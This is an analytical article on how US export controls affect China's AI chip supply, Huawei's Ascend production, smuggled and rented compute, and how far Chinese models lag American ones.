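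Other news besides the rule contributed to the rally. An investment director quoted by Yicai also mentioned expectations that Huawei would raise output of its Ascend 950 and 960 chips to more than 100,000 a month. That is over 1.2 million a year, well above the 750,000 it reportedly planned for 2026. Huafeng would gain from that increase even if BIS had not changed its rules in November.

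## Whether the controls have limited Chinese AI

The controls may have reduced China's supply of chips more than its usable computing power, because Chinese companies can smuggle Nvidia's chips or rent them abroad. The controls may also have reduced China's computing power more than the quality of its models, because developers can learn to do more with fewer chips. China could still be short of computing power even if Huawei reaches the 100,000 accelerators a month that investors hoped for in November, but it could produce good models despite the shortage. The evidence is fairly good on chips but much weaker on models.

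### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are faster. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half a chip. It estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

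The estimate is based on how many accelerators each supply of memory could support. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from Changxin | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
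| Ascend 950DT | HBM from Changxin and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The last column follows from the chips' speeds, since a 950 is worth about half an H100 and a 910C about 0.79.

The stockpile calculation shows how the method works. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80%, or 10.4 million, of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China bought before the American control took effect. By the end of 2025 Huawei had put 1.2 million stacks into older 910B accelerators and 4.9 million into 910Cs. If one package in five fails, that production used up about 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million. At eight per 910C, the rest would make

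2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 accelerators.

HBM smuggled in 2025 adds another 150,000. This estimate is much less certain, because Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's memory.

The figure for Chinese HBM depends on how fast Changxin can expand. Epoch AI uses a forecast that Changxin will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of that increase will reach Huawei in 2027. Even the figure of 240,000 accelerators may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

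### Why the forecasts differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 Ascend chips that year to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026, because its foreign HBM would run out. Epoch AI expects output to nearly double. Their estimates of how much HBM China can make are similar, and the forecasts differ mainly because of the 950PR, which does not use HBM and accounts for half of Epoch AI's total. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei avoided part of the HBM shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR, a more specialised chip meant for prefill, where memory speed matters less. The chip reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C.

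The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 accelerators, or roughly 1 to 2% of the American total of 6.89 million. Feith cited this estimate to the Senate. It is lower than Epoch AI's 4% partly because the institute compares Huawei with all American production rather than with Nvidia alone.

Some forecasts seem to conflict only because some count dies and others count accelerators. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 910Cs, and mistaking dies for accelerators would double the estimate of Huawei's output.

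ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s in total, with Huawei accounting for 78%. If Huawei's share is the same in 2026, Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

The controls probably caused much of this shortfall. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, rather than 805,000, if it had had enough HBM for all its dies. The higher figure is hypothetical, but Samsung's rush of sales just before the control took effect suggests that Huawei would have kept buying.

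### Full factories and year-long waits

SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of over a year for the latest chips, according to a Maybank analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The 98% figure does not by itself show that China lacks factories for processor dies, because SMIC's capacity is mostly for older products. The company reported capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month in September, equal to about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected only 60,000 twelve-inch wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026, or 12% of that total.

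The Ascend 950 needs surprisingly little of it. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips measure 137 square millimetres, while each of the two main dies in an Ascend 950 measures about 400. With the same density of defects, the share of good dies would be

0.7^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%.

A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies, of which about 50 would be good. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.14 million dies, or about 43,000 wafers. That is less than one month of SMIC's advanced capacity, and would still be if a fifth of the packages failed. Huawei increased the number of good dies per wafer by shrinking the die. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres, and at the same defect density a wafer would produce only about 14 good ones.

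Production time is a bigger problem than wafer supply. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. A Chinese company that lost its foreign chips in November 2026 and ordered Ascends the same week would therefore wait until summer 2027, even if it were first in the queue and Huawei had the memory.

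Huawei does not seem to have the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needs. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December the company asked prospective buyers of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Huawei had already admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

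At a conference in February 2027, Huawei's researchers are due to present a possible remedy: a custom memory stack with 4,096 data lines. HBM4 has half as many, so Huawei's stack could match its bandwidth with each line running at half the speed, which would make less advanced memory chips more useful. The design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them, so Huawei cannot leave out bad chips. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, only 59% of the stacks will. The design is also still a long way from mass production.

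Domestic suppliers are meanwhile taking over the Chinese market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, gives TrendForce's shares of the market for AI servers:

| Supplier of the chips | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip companies | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

Estimates of these shares vary widely. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that Nvidia alone had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Among domestic suppliers, Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to take 62% in 2026 and Cambricon 14%, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. A large domestic share does not mean that chips are plentiful. If foreign chips disappeared and domestic output stayed the same, the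 domestic share would rise to 100%, but China would have fewer chips.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies draw on more than what Huawei and its domestic rivals make. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added up the supply from every source it could find, up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
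| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. On these figures, two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from foreign chips, and more than half came from chips that were either smuggled or outside China.

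A companion analysis by ChinaTalk started from demand instead and also arrived at 2.8 million. It estimated that running and training China's models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and then assumed that the whole stock of chips is busy only 20% of the time:

558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the chips were busy 40% of the time, the answer would be 1.4 million.

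Smuggling is hard to count because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted to China, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Its median is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells, and its median is about 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

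These totals measure theoretical speed, some of which is hard to use. The 910C's rated speed is 79% of an H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so large clusters of them may be less reliable. Chinese companies can probably train large models on chips abroad, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data there. A training job exchanges most of its data inside the data centre, and Chinese developers have rented overseas chips for training.

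Renting chips abroad grew quickly because it was legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, and that many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have signed five- to seven-year contracts. In October 2026 Tencent was reported to be renting 100,000 advanced chips through Oracle for $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*).

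Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%. The companies had plenty of room to rent more, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are commercially available to rent worldwide. The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies' overseas computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

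The institute made this projection before the United States restricted large-scale remote use in November 2026. The projected one-year growth of 1.8 million is more than one and a half times what all Chinese designers are likely to produce in 2026. If the rule stays in force, it could deprive Chinese companies of more computing power than their own industry makes.

### What Tencent and Alibaba said in November

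Tencent reported its results in the week the rule came out. Its president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would now take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the cloud business would not suffer, because it mainly runs finished models and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips to do so (Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

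Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more cautious about the cloud. The company's AI and cloud revenue had grown by 53% in a year, but Wu said growth in cloud revenue could slow to 30–45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. He also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's design unit, could already train very large models, but that production would not rise substantially until 2027 or 2028.

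Executives have reasons to reassure investors, so their admissions of harm are more believable than their confidence. They have also acted on those admissions. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget of at least 30 billion yuan to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Half of 30 billion yuan would buy 60,000 Ascend 950DTs at the price Huawei was quoting in September, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s. If the 100,000 chips in the Oracle deal are B200s, they are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s.

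These companies have money to spend. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times its level a year earlier. But Reuters' sources expect Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow in 2027 because domestic factories cannot make enough chips. Alibaba has said it may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Spending cuts caused by a lack of chips are better evidence of a shortage than complaints about the rules.

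Smaller developers are worse off than Tencent or Alibaba. They own fewer chips and may end up renting from these larger competitors. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas chips could stretch its main release cycle from six months to more than a year. Other Chinese chip designers cannot fill the gap quickly either. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering them towards 28 and 40 nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive accelerator.

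Beijing has made the shortage worse, so the American controls are not its only cause. According to Kok and colleagues, Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the shipment equalled two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year in computing power. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

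### Three months behind, or six

Comparisons of models usually measure the gap in time. If a Chinese model reaches a score in December that the best American model first reached in September, it is about three months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

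General benchmarks may make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, because developers everywhere know these tests and can train for them. Cybersecurity tasks often require a model to work through many steps without losing track of the task, and extra computing may help most with this kind of work. The comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models and unreleased American ones. A three-month gap represents a larger difference in ability when the whole field is moving fast, so that difference can grow even if the gap in time stays constant.

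The gap may soon widen. If Moonshot's release cycle stretches from six months to a year, the average age of its newest model will rise from three months to six. The average gap would then grow by three months even if each new model came as close to the American leaders on its release day as before. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, together with efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying American models, could widen the gap through 2027. It also quotes a Chinese industry analyst who agrees that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

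### What a small gap leaves open

At first sight, a delay of three months suggests that the controls have failed. A rough calculation shows why that is too quick. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given score to a sixth each year. A developer with a sixth of the leader's computing power would then be a year behind, other things being equal. To be only three months behind, it would need

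6^(−3 ÷ 12) ≈ 64%

of the leader's computing power. Moonshot almost certainly has much less. The American developer xAI alone had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 64% of that would be about 15% of all the computing power in ChinaTalk's total for China. Either the benchmarks understate the gap, or Chinese developers make up for missing chips in other ways.

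Chinese developers can respond to the controls by using computing power more efficiently, and scarcity gives them a stronger reason than most to do so. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes more models designed for Chinese hardware and a growing use of downloadable models that need less computing. The controls may have made Chinese developers better in this respect. But DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, so American companies can adopt them too, and those companies still have more chips to use them on.

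Another is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, because the American company has already paid for that work. Feith says Chinese companies do it on a large scale and calls it mass theft, and a White House memo raised the problem in April 2026. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from it. Distillation would explain why these models stay close behind without overtaking, since a developer can only copy a model that already exists. It would also mean that restricting both chips and copying works better than restricting either alone.

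Chinese developers have also trained models on the chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at about 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Developers had bought some of it legally before the rules tightened. They could also rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia until November 2026. A good Chinese model from those years is therefore evidence that the controls had gaps, but weak evidence of what would happen if the gaps closed.

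The shortage does not prove that the controls have worked either. Chips and memory are scarce all over the world, so Chinese companies would probably face some waiting without any controls. Beijing also turned away H200s it could have had. If the aim is to keep China's best models well behind America's, the controls have not achieved very much, because those models are only three months behind.

Neither side can compare today's China with a China that never faced controls. Researchers can model how many chips China would have had without them. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China legally or illegally, and that this lead would shrink dramatically if Washington approved the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip. How good Chinese models would have been is much harder to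 model because that also depends on talent, data, methods and what developers choose to build. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was about six months behind by Raschka's measure, further than Kimi, although Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. The comparison is loose because American companies keep their best models closed, but it suggests that access to chips is only one of several influences on model quality.

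The November rule offers a better test of whether the controls limit Chinese AI than anything so far. Moonshot and Z.AI relied on overseas chips, while Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent have more chips of their own in China. If the rule matters, Moonshot and Z.AI should slow down more than the other three during 2027. Tighter limits on distillation would affect both groups, so they would distort this comparison less than they would distort a before-and-after one. The test would need adjusting if the larger companies also lose a lot of rented capacity, as Tencent may.

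### Speed, scale of use and bargaining with Beijing

The evidence that controls slow Chinese developers is strongest for training new models, and especially for restrictions on renting. Two companies reported delays within about two weeks of the November rule. This effect could fade fairly soon if the rule is easy to avoid. Otherwise it will probably last until at least 2027 or 2028, when Alibaba expects T-Head's production to rise and Changxin should be making far more HBM.

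Restrictions on HBM and on lithography will matter at different times. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output is

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's.

Epoch AI expects the factors to be 11 and 9 by 2028, which multiply to a gap of about 100. Memory restrictions account for most of the gap now, but by then the slower Chinese dies will matter almost as much. SMIC's dies are slower mainly because it has no EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to build its own until after 2030. Lithography controls should therefore continue to have an effect after memory controls have lost much of theirs.

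How widely China can use AI depends on how much computing power it has, so it does not need to catch up with Nvidia. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, according to an official estimate quoted by Tao, and Tencent says domestic chips can support its cloud business. Morgan Stanley found that Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's newest chip produce 50 to 150% more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20. The limits are visible in more demanding services, such as DeepSeek's largest model, and in Alibaba's forecast for its cloud. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. China could therefore have much more computing power and still be far behind the US in total capacity.

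As a bargaining tool, the controls have had mixed results. Beijing's requests help show which controls hurt. In trade talks in 2025, it asked Washington to relax the restrictions on HBM but not those on TSMC or lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to get China to ship rare earths and magnets again, so Washington did get something in return for the H20. But China could ask for the chip only because it had a chokepoint of its own, and Feith says a threat of Chinese retaliation also led the administration to shelve its restrictions on affiliates of listed companies.

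If Washington trades a control away, it also loses that control's effect on Chinese AI. Each concession is worth less as Chinese products improve, and the H20 has already lost much of its value. HBM is probably the most valuable concession Washington could still offer, since Huawei is asking its own customers to find some. If Changxin expands as planned, offering HBM will be worth much less by 2028.
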